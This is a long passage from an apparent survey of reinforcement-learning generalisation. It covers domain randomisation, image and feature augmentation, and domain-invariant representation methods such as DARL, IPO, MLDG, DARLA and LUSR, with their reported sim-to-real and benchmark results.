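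Trying the short road first gives the higher average, but trying the long road first guarantees 6 instead of 5, so the best order depends on whether the average or the worst case matters more. With either order, the van must already have learned to turn back at barriers, which it could not learn in a source environment where both roads are always open.

An agent can also respond usefully to this uncertainty without gathering information. Ghosh and colleagues introduced LEEP, which trains several policies on different subsets of the training levels and combines them into one. The combined policy has no memory, but disagreement between the separate policies makes it less committed to a single action where the training levels leave the right choice uncertain. LEEP improved returns on new levels in Procgen.

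### Policies that learn from failed attempts

Some forms of meta-learning, which trains an agent to learn quickly, also rely on memory. RL², an early example, uses a recurrent network whose internal state carries over from one episode to the next, so the network can learn from earlier episodes without changing its weights. VariBAD extends this by training the internal state to predict rewards and transitions. Kirk and colleagues exclude much of meta-reinforcement learning from their survey but include RL² and VariBAD because both can often perform well within the first episode.

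Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scouting the Dynamics Gap*, apply meta-learning to robots that handle objects with hidden properties, such as a bar whose centre of mass is off to one side. In their method, SCOUT, the policy and a dynamics model share a vector that represents a belief about the object. After each attempt, SCOUT adjusts this vector by gradient descent to reduce the error between the predicted and actual outcomes, while all network weights stay frozen. During training, SCOUT learns a starting belief and network weights for which these adjustments lead to better actions.

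The SCOUT paper argues that PAD treats a change in physics as a change in perception, because PAD can only update its encoder. It also argues that policies which infer the context from history have no explicit error signal to correct a wrong belief. In simulation, SCOUT needed the fewest attempts on all five tasks, and an earlier method that replans from predicted video needed about 1.6 times as many. However, SCOUT learns from failed attempts, so it cannot adapt before the score is final if an episode consists of one attempt. It can meet the single-episode standard if an episode contains ten attempts at the same object.

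### When the first steps cannot help

The van loses only 1 by taking the detour because a barrier stops it safely. If the short road instead ended at a collapsed bridge and the van drove into the river, it would earn 0 in A, as it did when it could not turn back. A legged robot has the same problem if it falls before it has detected that the floor is slippery.

An agent may learn nothing from its first step, even if that step is harmless. In Biedenkapp's one-state example, the agent can identify the context only from rewards, so it can't do so if it receives no reward signal after deployment, however long its memory. Similarly, an agent driving a car may learn nothing about the car's grip in a fast corner until it enters one.

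The agent may also misinterpret the information it receives. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tested a frozen model that predicts the next state of a grid world from a set of example transitions. The model had trained on individual mechanisms, and its accuracy on unfamiliar pairs of them rose from 31.6% with no examples to 69.3% with 256. Examples also improved its overall accuracy on an unfamiliar rule, in which a gate sometimes blocks horizontal movement. But accuracy fell in the cases where the gate should block movement, because the model often predicted movement through it. A planner using this model could therefore be more confident after adapting than before that it can move through a gate that blocks it.

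Updating a policy on site also makes its safety harder to check. Alfarra and colleagues returned their adapted policies to ordinary flat ground in simulation and found that they performed as well as the original. An auditor would have to repeat such tests as the weights changed, and in conditions other than flat ground. With SPARC, the auditor can test the final network before deployment. However, the network's behaviour still depends on the history it receives, and an unfamiliar target may produce histories that no test included.

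## Training on artificially varied environments

A policy that infers its surroundings from recent history can only recognise conditions similar to those in its training. Developers who don't know the target environment can widen the range of training conditions through domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's appearance or physics. Pure domain randomisation requires no target data, but developers must still guess how the target might differ from the simulator.

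### Averaging over simulated worlds

At the start of each episode, the simulator draws its settings $\xi$, such as masses, friction coefficients or wall colours, from a distribution $\rho$ that the developers choose. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, train the policy to maximise its average return over these draws:

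$$J_\rho(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\rho}\big[\mathcal{R}(\pi,\mathcal{M}_\xi)\big].$$

This has the same form as the average over test contexts, which is what developers care about. But here they have made up $\rho$ themselves, and they hope the target will resemble another draw from it.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) explains why varying appearance during training can work. An image depends on things that matter for the task, such as an object's position, and on things that don't, such as its texture. If training averages over many textures and the right answer never depends on them, a network that relies on texture keeps making mistakes, so training pushes it to ignore texture. For example, a detector that finds a cube by its red colour fails when the simulator paints the cube green.

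Physics is harder, because the right action often does depend on friction or mass. A policy that can't detect the difference has to compromise, and the best compromise depends on $\rho$. Suppose the delivery van from the two-road example can neither see the barriers nor turn back. Its developers block the short road in half of the training episodes and the long road in the other half. Always taking the short road earns 5 on average and always taking the long one earns 3, so the van learns to take the short road. If the short road is blocked in the target, the van earns nothing, even though half of its training episodes looked exactly like the target. Blocking the short road in more than 62.5% of episodes would make the van learn to take the long road instead, and it would then earn nothing in a target where the long road is blocked.

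So it isn't enough for the target to fall within the training range. The guarantee that Ye and colleagues proved for average performance doesn't help either, because a real town isn't drawn from a distribution that developers invented.

### Where the ranges come from

Yao and colleagues distinguish target-informed from target-free randomisation. Target-informed methods, such as SimOpt, use real images or trial runs to set the randomisation ranges. In target-free randomisation, developers set the ranges using their own judgement.

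*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes randomisation as a method for targets that are unknown or hard to train in, but adds that developers usually first build a simulator close to the real environment, calibrate it against the physical system, and then randomise around it. Measurements of the physical system are target data, so a policy with "no real-world training" may still depend a good deal on data from the target.

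Papers also label these methods differently. Target-free randomisation fits the zero-shot rule of Kirk and colleagues and the definition of domain generalisation in *Learning to Generalize*. Yao and colleagues call their target-free method domain generalisation. Park and Lee list randomisation and domain generalisation as separate approaches. Peng and colleagues describe randomisation as a technique for adaptation, although their policies never trained on the real robot.

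### From finding objects to pushing them

An early success did not involve reinforcement learning. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate simple shapes on a table using only simulated images. They varied the textures, lights, camera position and number of distracting objects, but did not try to make the images realistic. The average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 real webcam images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on the simulated training data. They had placed the simulated camera roughly where the real one stood before shifting it at random, so they used some knowledge of the target environment.

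Peng and colleagues applied the idea to physics, with a robot arm that pushes a puck to a marked spot. They randomised 95 parameters, often over wide ranges. The mass of each link of the arm, for example, could vary from a quarter of its normal value to four times that value. On the real arm, a memoryless policy trained without randomisation failed in all ten attempts. The same kind of policy trained with randomisation succeeded in 67% of 12 attempts, and one with a recurrent memory succeeded in 89% of 28. Memory allowed the policy to adjust to the physics it encountered instead of using one compromise for all conditions.

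They then held some parameters fixed during training to see which ones mattered. Without random variation in the time between actions, the recurrent policy's success rate on the real arm fell from 89% to 29%, and without simulated sensor noise it fell to 25%. Fixing the masses of the arm's links lowered it only to 64%. Each figure comes from 12 to 28 attempts, but the differences are large. A developer who varied mass and friction but overlooked delays would have trained a poor policy, and could not have discovered the omission by testing in the simulator.

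### Grasping before and after real practice

In *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim*, James, Wohlhart and colleagues (2018) measured how much randomisation achieves compared with real target data, using robot arms that pick unfamiliar objects out of a tray. They trained several policies in simulation with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, tested them on the real robots, and then continued training them there.

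The researchers compared training in a plain simulator, with uniform colours and fixed lighting, with training under three levels of visual randomisation and with their own method, RCAN, which uses randomisation indirectly. RCAN is a network that takes a randomised image and redraws the scene as the plain simulator would show it. The simulator can render the same scene in both styles, so the training pairs require no real images. After deployment, RCAN redraws each real camera image as if it were another random variation, and the grasping policy receives both the redrawn image and the original.

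| Training | Success in simulation | Success on real robots | After 5,000 further real grasps | After 28,000 further real grasps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulator | 99% | 21% | 30% | not tested |
| Mild randomisation | 98% | 37% | 85% | not tested |
| Medium randomisation | 98% | 35% | 77% | not tested |
| Heavy randomisation | 98% | 33% | 85% | 92% |
| RCAN | 99% | 70% | 91% | 94% |
| 580,000 real grasps, no simulation | not applicable | 87% | 85% | 96% |

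All the policies trained in simulation performed almost perfectly there, so their simulated success rates could not be used to predict success on the robots. Heavy randomisation did no better than mild randomisation. The mild version also used a little target data, since its backgrounds included six images taken from the real camera's viewpoint.

The benefit of randomisation was much larger after real practice. With 5,000 real grasps, which took about a day to collect, the randomised policies gained between 42 and 52 percentage points, while the policy trained without randomisation gained 9. James and colleagues suggest that randomisation forces the network to learn general visual features, which then adjust quickly to a new environment. They tracked two policies during practice, mild randomisation and RCAN, and both made most of their improvement within the first 2,000 grasps.

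RCAN's 70% is a strong result for a method without real images, and double what direct randomisation achieved. But a day of rewarded practice took even the mildly randomised policy to 85%. Practice also repaired a particular fault in RCAN. Its redrawn images contained small errors that could look like an object in the gripper, so the policy rarely noticed a failed grasp and tried again. After practice it began to do so. (GraspGAN's results came from a different grasping system and different objects, so they can't be ranked against these.)

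### Changing the image after it is rendered

Unlike scene randomisation, image augmentation doesn't require control of the simulator. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) explains that augmentation is limited to changes developers can make after an image has been rendered, such as cropping it or shifting its colours. It needs few resources and works with recorded data, but it can't change the friction of a floor or show what was hidden behind a box.

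Augmentation can also change the correct answer. Mirroring a photograph is harmless when the task is to recognise a cat, but it turns a left bend in a road into a right bend, so the driver must steer the other way. Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that augmentation can fail when the target differs in ways that the changes made in training don't cover. Strong augmentation can also make training unstable, which a method called SVEA tries to reduce.

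### XFD: protecting the pixels that matter

Yao and colleagues designed XFD to vary images while preserving what the policy needs to see. They tested it on small self-driving robots that follow a lane and avoid obstacles.

XFD starts with a frozen teacher policy that was trained with ordinary visual randomisation. For each simulated image $I$, the attribution method DeepLIFT estimates how much each pixel contributes to the teacher's commands to the two wheels. These estimates form a map $A$ with values from 0 (no contribution) to 1 (the largest contribution).

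XFD then uses a Fourier transform, which expresses the image as a sum of wave patterns. The amplitude of each pattern is its strength, and the phase fixes its position. Changing amplitudes mostly alters texture, lighting and colour, while the phases preserve edges and shapes. XFD changes the amplitudes at random, keeps the phases, and converts the result back into an image $I^F$. Finally it blends the two images pixel by pixel:

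$$\tilde I = I + (1-A)\odot(I^F-I).$$

Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.4 in the original image and 0.8 in the altered one. If it lies on a lane marking and has an attribution of 0.9, its new brightness is 0.44. If it lies in the background and has an attribution of 0.1, its new brightness is 0.76.

A second policy, the student, learns to drive from the blended images by reinforcement learning. It trains on unaltered images until it can drive reasonably well, and then the alterations gradually become stronger. Additional losses penalise the student when its actions on an altered image differ from the teacher's on the clean one, or when it relies on pixels that the teacher ignored. However, if the teacher steers by an accidental feature of the background, XFD preserves that feature and encourages the student to use it too.

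All the policies were trained on simulated Map 2. Maps 1 and 3 were new to them, and Maps 4 and 5 were physical tracks. The table gives the average distance driven.

| Test | Plain policy | Random variation (the teacher) | XFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Map 1, lane following | 10.95 | 10.54 | 11.39 |
| Simulated Map 2, lane following | 5.88 | 10.22 | 11.00 |
| Simulated Map 3, lane following | 4.04 | 9.09 | 10.72 |
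| Simulated Map 3, with obstacles | 4.13 | 8.30 | 10.96 |
| Real Map 4, lane following | 1.37 | 4.06 | 10.26 |
| Real Map 4, with obstacles | 1.42 | 2.77 | 9.95 |
| Real Map 5, lane following | 0.77 | 2.91 | 9.63 |
| Real Map 5, with obstacles | 0.98 | 2.85 | 9.77 |

On the physical tracks, the teacher usually stopped early, while XFD drove about as far as it had in simulation. The simulated results are harder to interpret because the plain policy drove only 5.88 even on the map where it had trained. Its short distance on Map 3 therefore partly reflects a failure to learn the task during training. On Map 1, the plain policy drove farther than the teacher.

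XFD also strayed farther from the centre of the lane in several tests. Yao and colleagues say that the other policies often deviated less because they drove cautiously or stopped early. That is plausible on the real tracks, but on Map 1 the plain policy drove nearly as far as XFD with less than half the average deviation (0.033 against 0.080).

Each figure is an average over ten runs of the same trained policy. The reported variation therefore measures how consistently that policy drove, not how much the result would change if training were repeated, which can matter a lot in reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues also tuned the random variation for the best training performance in simulation, which may not be the best setting for transfer. They compared the two baselines only with the complete method, so the results can't separate the effect of the altered images from that of the teacher's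 guidance.

Nor did they compare XFD with a policy adapted to real images, so the experiment doesn't test their objection to adaptation.

### Adding noise to the policy's features

Zelezetsky and colleagues add noise to the features that a network computes from the image, instead of varying the simulator or the image itself. They first study how a change of scenery affects those features.

The researchers built a simple platform game, LSP-Env, in which they could change the background, add moving distractors or redraw the player's character while keeping the task the same. The network turned each image into 256 numbers, or features. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and the first ten directions accounted for more than 88% of the variance during training. Visual changes mostly moved the features along these same ten directions, which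 accounted for between 85% and 96% of the squared shift in the average features, depending on the type of change.

The network was thus representing unfamiliar scenery mostly through unusual values of familiar features. The policy then had to act on combinations of values it had rarely met. Their method, latent space perturbation (LSP), exposes it to such values in training. If $z$ is the feature vector, $v_i$ is the $i$-th main direction and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the features along it, the policy receives

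$$\hat z = z + \sum_i p_i\,\sigma_i\,\varepsilon_i\,v_i ,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and $p_i$ sets the strength. With $p_i=0.8$ and $\sigma_i=5$, the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of 4. LSP needs only features from the training environment, and it slowed training by about 9%.

In LSP-Env, LSP raised the peak average return by up to 20%. In five Procgen games, it did better on new levels than the same algorithm without noise. It had the highest final return on Bigfish and was slightly ahead on Dodgeball, but the CTRL method clearly beat it on Heist. RAD, a simple form of image augmentation, also reached high returns on Jumper, and another method roughly matched LSP on Plunder. LSP also improved results with simulated robot arms in RL-ViGen. On a door-opening task, the average reward was near 20 with LSP and roughly 13 without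 it.

Zelezetsky and colleagues also tried adding equal noise in every direction, which made performance worse than adding none. They conclude that the benefit comes from choosing the right directions. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the choice of direction, because equal noise also ignores how much the features normally vary in each direction and can swamp those in which they hardly vary.

The amount of noise matters because a main direction can carry information about the task as well as the scenery. In LSP-Env, performance peaked at a noise strength of about 0.9 and fell beyond that. Disturbing the leading direction changed the policy's actions most in Heist, which worked best with relatively weak noise. Each game had its own noise schedule and strength, and the reported settings are the best ones found. If scores on new levels guided that choice, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz would count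 it as selection on test data.

LSP also relies on the target's scenery shifting the features along directions that already vary in training. Zelezetsky and colleagues tested this by inverting all the colours and, separately, by changing the background, distractors and character together. Both changes shifted the features in new directions, and LSP's advantage shrank.

### When variety is missing or does harm

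Randomisation cannot cover some differences between simulation and reality because the simulator has no setting for them. Tobin and colleagues list physical effects that simulators of the time did not capture, including parts that bend, slack in gears, wear and the movement of fluids. Wider ranges for friction and mass may happen to make a policy tolerant of a worn gear, but developers cannot know this until they try it.

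Xu and Tran (2026) found in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies* that randomising everything can backfire. Their task was to swing up a pendulum attached to a motorised cart. The first controller, trained without randomisation, switched the motor so violently that it broke a wheel within two seconds. Xu and Tran then smoothed the commands and trained new controllers with different amounts of randomisation.

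Only one controller, trained with three motor parameters varied by up to 5%, worked on the real cart. Controllers trained with four parameters or all of them varied by up to 10% failed, although the versions with gradually increasing randomisation had swung the pendulum up in 88 of 100 simulations with severe disturbances. Xu and Tran changed the number of parameters, the size of the variation and, in one case, the pace of training, so they can't tell which of these caused the failures. They present the result as evidence from a limited set of tests. Their model was also close to the real cart before randomisation, which leaves less for randomisation to correct and makes unrealistic variation more harmful.

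In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) built 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. Many had random noise in the transition probabilities, so an action could occasionally lead somewhere the normal rules forbid. They trained one agent in the noisy game and another in the normal game, then tested both in the noisy game. Surprisingly, the agent trained without noise scored higher in several variants. The effect's name comes from tennis, where a beginner may learn more on a calm indoor court than in the wind.

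The same thing happened with some changes to the rules, such as letting ghosts teleport, but not in every case. In one Pac-Man maze, for example, the agent trained in the noisy game did better. The agents trained without noise tended to do worse when the two agents had explored different combinations of states and actions, probably because the noisy game had taken its agent into situations that the other had never practised.

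Noise-free training can give better results because agents learn from limited experience, in this case 1,000 episodes, and noise makes it harder to tell which actions led to a good score. It has no advantage in principle, since the best possible policy for the noisy game is by definition at least as good there as any policy learned elsewhere. Randomisation also makes learning harder, because each new source of variation gives the agent more to learn. Sometimes it is still worthwhile, as it was for Peng and colleagues' robot arm, which never succeeded without it. Bono and colleagues used small games and mostly simple algorithms that store a value for each state and action, and they leave open whether the effect extends to deep reinforcement learning or to real environments.

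## Learning features that hold across several training domains

Domain randomisation mixes many variations together, and the network has to learn which ones to ignore. Developers can make this easier by recording which training domain each experience came from. Suppose a robot trains in four warehouses that differ only in the colour of their walls. A policy that relies on the shape of the shelves rather than wall colour is using a feature that holds in all four warehouses and may hold in a fifth.

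Learning features that hold across several training domains requires no data from the new domain. It works only if the training domains differ in ways that don't affect the right action, and if the new domain differs from them in similar ways. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) explains that many domain generalisation methods reduce the differences among source domains, while feature-based adaptation reduces the differences between training and test domains. The two approaches can use the same loss function and differ only in the data.

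### Hiding the training domain from the policy

Li, François-Lavet and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DARL, which trains an encoder $E$ to turn each image $o$ into features $z=E(o)$ that don't reveal the training domain. A critic uses the features to estimate future reward, and a classifier uses them to guess the domain label $y$. The classifier's loss is

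$$\mathcal{L}_D=-\log P_D(y\mid z).$$

Training adjusts the classifier to reduce this loss and the encoder to increase it. The encoder therefore minimises, in effect, $\mathcal{L}_Q-\lambda\beta\,\mathcal{L}_D$, where $\mathcal{L}_Q$ is the critic's prediction error and $\beta$ is a fixed weight. The factor $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first million steps, because the classifier's early predictions are mostly noise. With four training domains, $\mathcal{L}_D$ is zero if the classifier always gives the correct domain a probability of 1, and $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, if it always gives all four the same probability.

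The technique comes from DANN, an adaptation method that aligns labelled source images with unlabelled target images. WAPPO, an adaptation method for reinforcement learning, likewise aligns a single source domain with images from the target. DARL's classifier is instead trained to distinguish four training domains.

A DARL agent earns rewards in every domain it aligns, so its training return would fall if its features failed to distinguish states that need different actions. The counterexample of Zhao and colleagues had no such check, because only target labels could reveal the error. DARL has no such check for the new domain either.

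The researchers trained agents on four simulated control tasks, each with four still backgrounds, and tested them on two new backgrounds with different lines and colours. DARL had higher test returns on all four tasks than the same algorithm trained on the same backgrounds without the classifier. The researchers then tested the policies against video backgrounds. On a running task, the standard algorithm lost 74.1% of its return in the environment whose features were furthest from those seen in training, while DARL lost 23.5% in its own furthest environment. The results are averages over three seeds, and the environments differed only in their backgrounds.

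### Looking for one policy that is best in every training domain

DARL removes whatever reveals the domain. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, instead look for features on which a single policy is optimal in every training domain. Their method, IPO, has the objective

$$\max_{\Phi,\pi}\sum_d R^d(\pi\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi\in\arg\max_{\bar\pi}R^d(\bar\pi\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } d.$$

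Here $\Phi$ turns observations into features, $\pi$ uses them to choose actions, and $R^d$ is the average return in training domain $d$. Training on pooled domains maximises the same sum without the constraint.

The main illustration of IPO is a grid world in which a robot has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The keys are red in one training domain, green in the other and grey in the test. The robot receives colours as numbers, with red as 0, green as 1 and grey as 5, so grey is well outside the range it trained on. Both IPO and a standard algorithm trained on the pooled domains scored 0.94 with red and green keys, equivalent to reaching the goal in about 17 steps. With grey keys, IPO averaged 0.85 and pooled training 0.80. IPO was also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across ten seeds, compared with 0.12 for pooled training.

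Sonar and colleagues say that the ideal features here would leave out colour. The constraint doesn't strictly require this, because a policy could follow one good rule for red keys and another for green keys, and so be optimal in both training domains, but still do something useless with grey keys.

The constraint has more effect when a cue is helpful in one training domain and misleading in another. Suppose the goal is in either the left or the right room, and the key's colour and a mark on the floor each hint at which. The mark is right 65% of the time in both training domains. The colour is right 95% of the time in one and 40% in the other, or 67.5% on average, so a policy trained on the pooled data follows the colour. IPO can't learn to follow the colour, because doing so is best in the first domain but not in the second. It learns to follow the mark, which is the best use of the mark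 in both domains. Its success rate in training is 2.5 percentage points lower, but if the colour is right only 10% of the time in a new domain, the IPO policy still succeeds 65% of the time and the pooled policy 10%.

The exact problem is hard to solve, so IPO treats it as a game. Each training domain has its own policy, and the agent acts on the average of them all. IPO updates the policies in turn, each to raise the average policy's return in its own domain. Under mild conditions, the points where no policy can improve that return by changing alone correspond to the invariant policies. In the key task, Sonar and colleagues passed the observations through unchanged instead of learning $\Phi$, so the averaged policy had to learn to ignore colour.

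Another experiment used a simple control problem in which the agent receives the full state and 1,000 distracting numbers that depend on the state differently in each domain. The table gives the cost in a new domain (lower is better).

| Training method | 2 domains | 3 domains | 5 domains | 10 domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, one-layer policy | 97.7 | 90.0 | 78.6 | 68.8 |
| Pooled, two-layer policy | 86.2 | 75.3 | 64.5 | 51.4 |
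| IPO, observations unchanged | 78.8 | 64.8 | 52.3 | 43.2 |
| IPO, learned features | 71.3 | 62.7 | 53.9 | 45.3 |
| Best policy given the true state | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 |

IPO did better at every number of training domains, but every method improved with more domains. The two-layer pooled policy trained on ten domains did about as well as IPO trained on five.

In a third test, a simulated robot with a hook learned to open doors with a hinge friction of 0 or 0.1. At a friction of 1.5, IPO opened 81.0% of doors and pooled training 78.2%, a small difference given standard deviations of about 13 points. The strategies differed more clearly, as IPO learned to hook the handle in all five runs, while pooled training usually pushed with the outside of the hook, which works less reliably on stiff doors.

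### Rehearsing the move to a new domain

Li and colleagues, in *Learning to Generalize*, don't specify what the features should be like. Their method, MLDG, repeatedly splits the training domains into a practice set and a mock-test set, and looks for updates that help on both. With policy weights $\Theta$, practice loss $F$ and mock-test loss $G$, it minimises

$$F(\Theta)+\beta\,G\big(\Theta-\alpha\nabla F(\Theta)\big).$$

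The second term is the mock-test loss after one learning step of size $\alpha$ on the practice domains. For reinforcement learning, both losses are negative returns, so the agent has to act in the mock-test domains with the updated policy. For small steps, the objective is approximately

$$F(\Theta)+\beta\,G(\Theta)-\alpha\beta\,\nabla F(\Theta)\cdot\nabla G(\Theta).$$

The last term lowers the objective when the gradients of the two losses point in similar directions. Suppose increasing one weight would lower both losses, with gradients of −2 and −1. Their product is 2, which lowers the objective. If the same change would instead raise the mock-test loss, with gradients of −2 and 1, the product is −2 and the objective rises. Training therefore favours weights from which the same change would reduce the loss on both sets of domains.

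Li and colleagues tested MLDG on two classic problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a mountain. Each problem had nine domains, six for training and three held out. Each update used four of the six training domains for practice and the other two as mock tests. The table shows results on the held-out domains, averaged over ten runs. The maximum score for the pole is 200, and the car loses a point for every step.

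| Training method | Pole: new lengths | Pole: new lengths and cart masses | Car: failed attempts | Car: score when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random domain | 133.7 | 98.2 | 55% | −191.1 |
| Six domains pooled | 97.4 | 144.2 | 5% | −141.4 |
| MLDG | 165.3 | 170.8 | 5% | −125.7 |
| MLDG, gradient-norm variant | 175.3 | 165.0 | 100% | none |

MLDG clearly beat pooled training on the pole tasks. When only the pole's length varied, pooling did worse than training in one domain, although its result varied widely (standard deviation 73). The gradient-norm variant, which penalises large mock-test gradients, was the best method on that task but never succeeded on the car task. The networks had only 50 hidden units, and the held-out domains were drawn at random from the same list as the training domains, so these results are weak evidence about performance in a very different target.

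### Learning the factors of a scene before learning to act

DARLA, the method of Higgins and colleagues, needs varied images but no domain labels. Their example is an agent that must collect oranges and avoid apples. In the source, oranges appear in blue rooms and apples in red rooms, and in the target the rooms are swapped. An agent that represents "orange in a blue room" as a single thing will fail in the target. If it represents the fruit and the room separately, it can learn a rule that depends only on the fruit.

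DARLA first trains an encoder on images collected without rewards. The encoder compresses an image $x$ into a short list of numbers $z$, from which a decoder reconstructs the image. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second limits how much information $z$ can carry and pushes its components to vary independently. A large $\beta$ encourages each component to represent one factor, such as the position of the arm or the colour of the room. The encoder is then frozen, and a policy is trained on its output in the source environment and tested in the target environment.

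Across tasks and learning algorithms, DARLA's median return in the target was 2.7 times that of the baseline algorithms. (Higgins and colleagues also call this a 270% improvement, but that would mean 3.7 times.) Versions with less separated features did worse even though they were trained on the same images, so extra data alone doesn't explain the gain. Letting one of the algorithms adjust the encoder while it learned to act also made transfer considerably worse. However, source returns in the game tasks were about 20% lower with the frozen encoder than with an adjustable one.

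The targets differed in how new they were to DARLA's encoder. In the game tasks, the policy was tested with hats and cans in a pink room, a combination it had never trained on. But the encoder's training images showed every type of object in every room, including this combination. The tests with a simulated robot arm were stricter because they used object colours absent from both the encoder's and the policy's training, and mostly new camera positions. DARLA also transferred from simulation to a real arm.

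### LUSR's target images

Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Adaptation In Reinforcement Learning Via Latent Unified State Representation*, argue that DARLA separates the irrelevant factors but still passes them to the policy. Their method, LUSR, discards them. Its encoder divides each image's features into a general part and a domain-specific part. LUSR swaps the specific parts of two images from the same domain and trains the decoder to reconstruct both images. The specific part can therefore hold only what the two images share, such as the colour of the grass, while anything that differs between them, such as the shape of the road, must go into the general part. The decoder also draws the same general part in two different styles, and the encoder must recover that general part from both drawings. The policy learns from the general part alone, with rewards from one source domain.

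LUSR uses images from some of its target domains. In its main experiment, a car-racing game, the encoder trained on 100,000 images from the source domain and 100,000 from each of four "seen target domains". This is domain adaptation from unlabelled images for those four, although the policy never trained there. Xing and colleagues also tested domain generalisation, using two domains in which neither the encoder nor the policy had trained.

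| Method | Source score | Seen targets, share of source score | New mixture of known changes | New background colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUSR | 805 | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| DARLA, best $\beta$ for colour changes | 851 | −0.09 to 0.98 | −0.09 | 0.95 |
| Image translation | 709 | 0.99 to 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.96 |

LUSR's performance dropped little in the unseen domains, but these were similar to the seen ones. One combined changes that had appeared separately in the encoder's training data, and the other differed only in having a new background colour. In CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, the policy was trained in evening conditions and scored at least as well at noon and in heavy rain. Those tests don't distinguish between seen and unseen weather.

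The CARLA results also show why a transfer ratio can mislead. Image translation scored about 333 in all three conditions, so it transferred perfectly, but its policy was poor compared with LUSR's, which scored between 1,125 and 1,270.

### Stable features that are wrong for the target

A feature can be stable across the training domains by coincidence, especially if there are only two or three. IPO builds on invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which applies the same principle to classifiers. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) found that the most widely used version of IRM did not reliably achieve invariance and overfitted when the training environments were limited. Sonar and colleagues require diverse domains, and acknowledge that doing well in all possible domains may be impossible without further assumptions.

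More domains don't help if they all contain the same misleading cue. In the example with two hints, IPO rejected the key's colour because following it was the wrong choice in one training domain. If the colour had been right 95% of the time in one domain and 70% in the other, following it would have been best in both, and IPO would have kept it. The same problem arises in the fruit example if oranges appear only in blue rooms throughout training. "Go to blue" then earns as much reward as "go to oranges", even for an agent that represents fruit and room separately. DARLA's game tasks avoided this because some of the good and bad objects appeared in both rooms.

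Methods that remove differences between domains can also remove information the policy needs. Suppose a robot is trained in domains whose floors have different amounts of grip. It should slow down on a slippery floor, but any feature that reveals the grip also helps to identify the domain. DARL's loss would therefore train the encoder to remove that feature, and only the critic's loss would counteract this.

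*Online Prototype Alignment for Few-shot Policy Transfer* (2023) found that LUSR had a similar problem in Crafter, a survival game, where it put part of the information about objects' positions into the features it discards. LUSR's score fell from 7.97 in the source to 2.15 in the target, where a standard algorithm with no special representation scored 3.00 and DARLA scored 4.30. The paper's own method, which adapts using a small amount of experience in the target, scored 10.69.

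*Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem that features can be stable but irrelevant to the task. For example, a robot's shadow keeps its shape when the colours change, but the robot doesn't need it. The paper's method, T2RD, separates content from style much as LUSR does, but also requires the content features to predict the next step's content from the agent's action. The paper reports the best results to date on a set of simulated control and manipulation tasks. T2RD trains in one environment and creates variations by altering the images, so the results are evidence for combining augmentation with representation learning, not for training on several real domains.

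### Comparisons with pooled training

Most of the evidence on whether domain labels help comes from image classification, where researchers have compared many methods under the same conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found that no method they tested beat carefully tuned pooled training by more than one percentage point on average. The figures below are older results that *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* and *DGSAM* (2025) reprint. PACS, the first benchmark, has four domains (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), and each is held out in turn. The second benchmark also has four domains.

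| Method | PACS accuracy | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 85.5% | 46.1% |
| DANN, the basis of DARL | 83.7% | 46.7% |
| IRM, the basis of IPO | 83.5% | 47.6% |
| MLDG | 84.9% | not listed |
| CORAL, which matches feature statistics across domains | 86.2% | 47.7% |

None of the differences is large, and on the second benchmark the margins of error for single domains reach several points. MLDG had also lost its early advantage over pooled training. In their original PACS tests, which used an older network, Li and colleagues reported 70.0% for MLDG and 67.2% for pooled training.

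Invariance should prevent poor results in individual domains, which an average can hide. Dwork and colleagues point out that pooled training would prefer a rule with no errors in half the domains and an error of 0.5 in the rest to one with an error of 0.3 everywhere, because its average error is lower. But on sketches, the hardest PACS domain, pooled training scored 79.3%, ahead of IRM at 76.1% and DANN at 73.5%. On the second benchmark's hardest domain, IRM beat pooled training by about four points, roughly the margin of error for pooled training.

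In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) report that a simple classifier trained on pooled PACS data, using features from a large pretrained image model, reached 98.6% accuracy, equal to the best specialised method. They also cite Teterwak and colleagues (2025), who found that a better-tuned version of pooled training outperformed all recent methods on the standard benchmarks.

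Their explanation is that one classifier can be right in every domain of these benchmarks. A dog has the same label in a photograph or a sketch, so a flexible enough network can learn the right labels from pooled data without being told which domain each image came from. The same reasoning should apply to a robot that does the same task in front of different backgrounds, provided it has enough varied experience.

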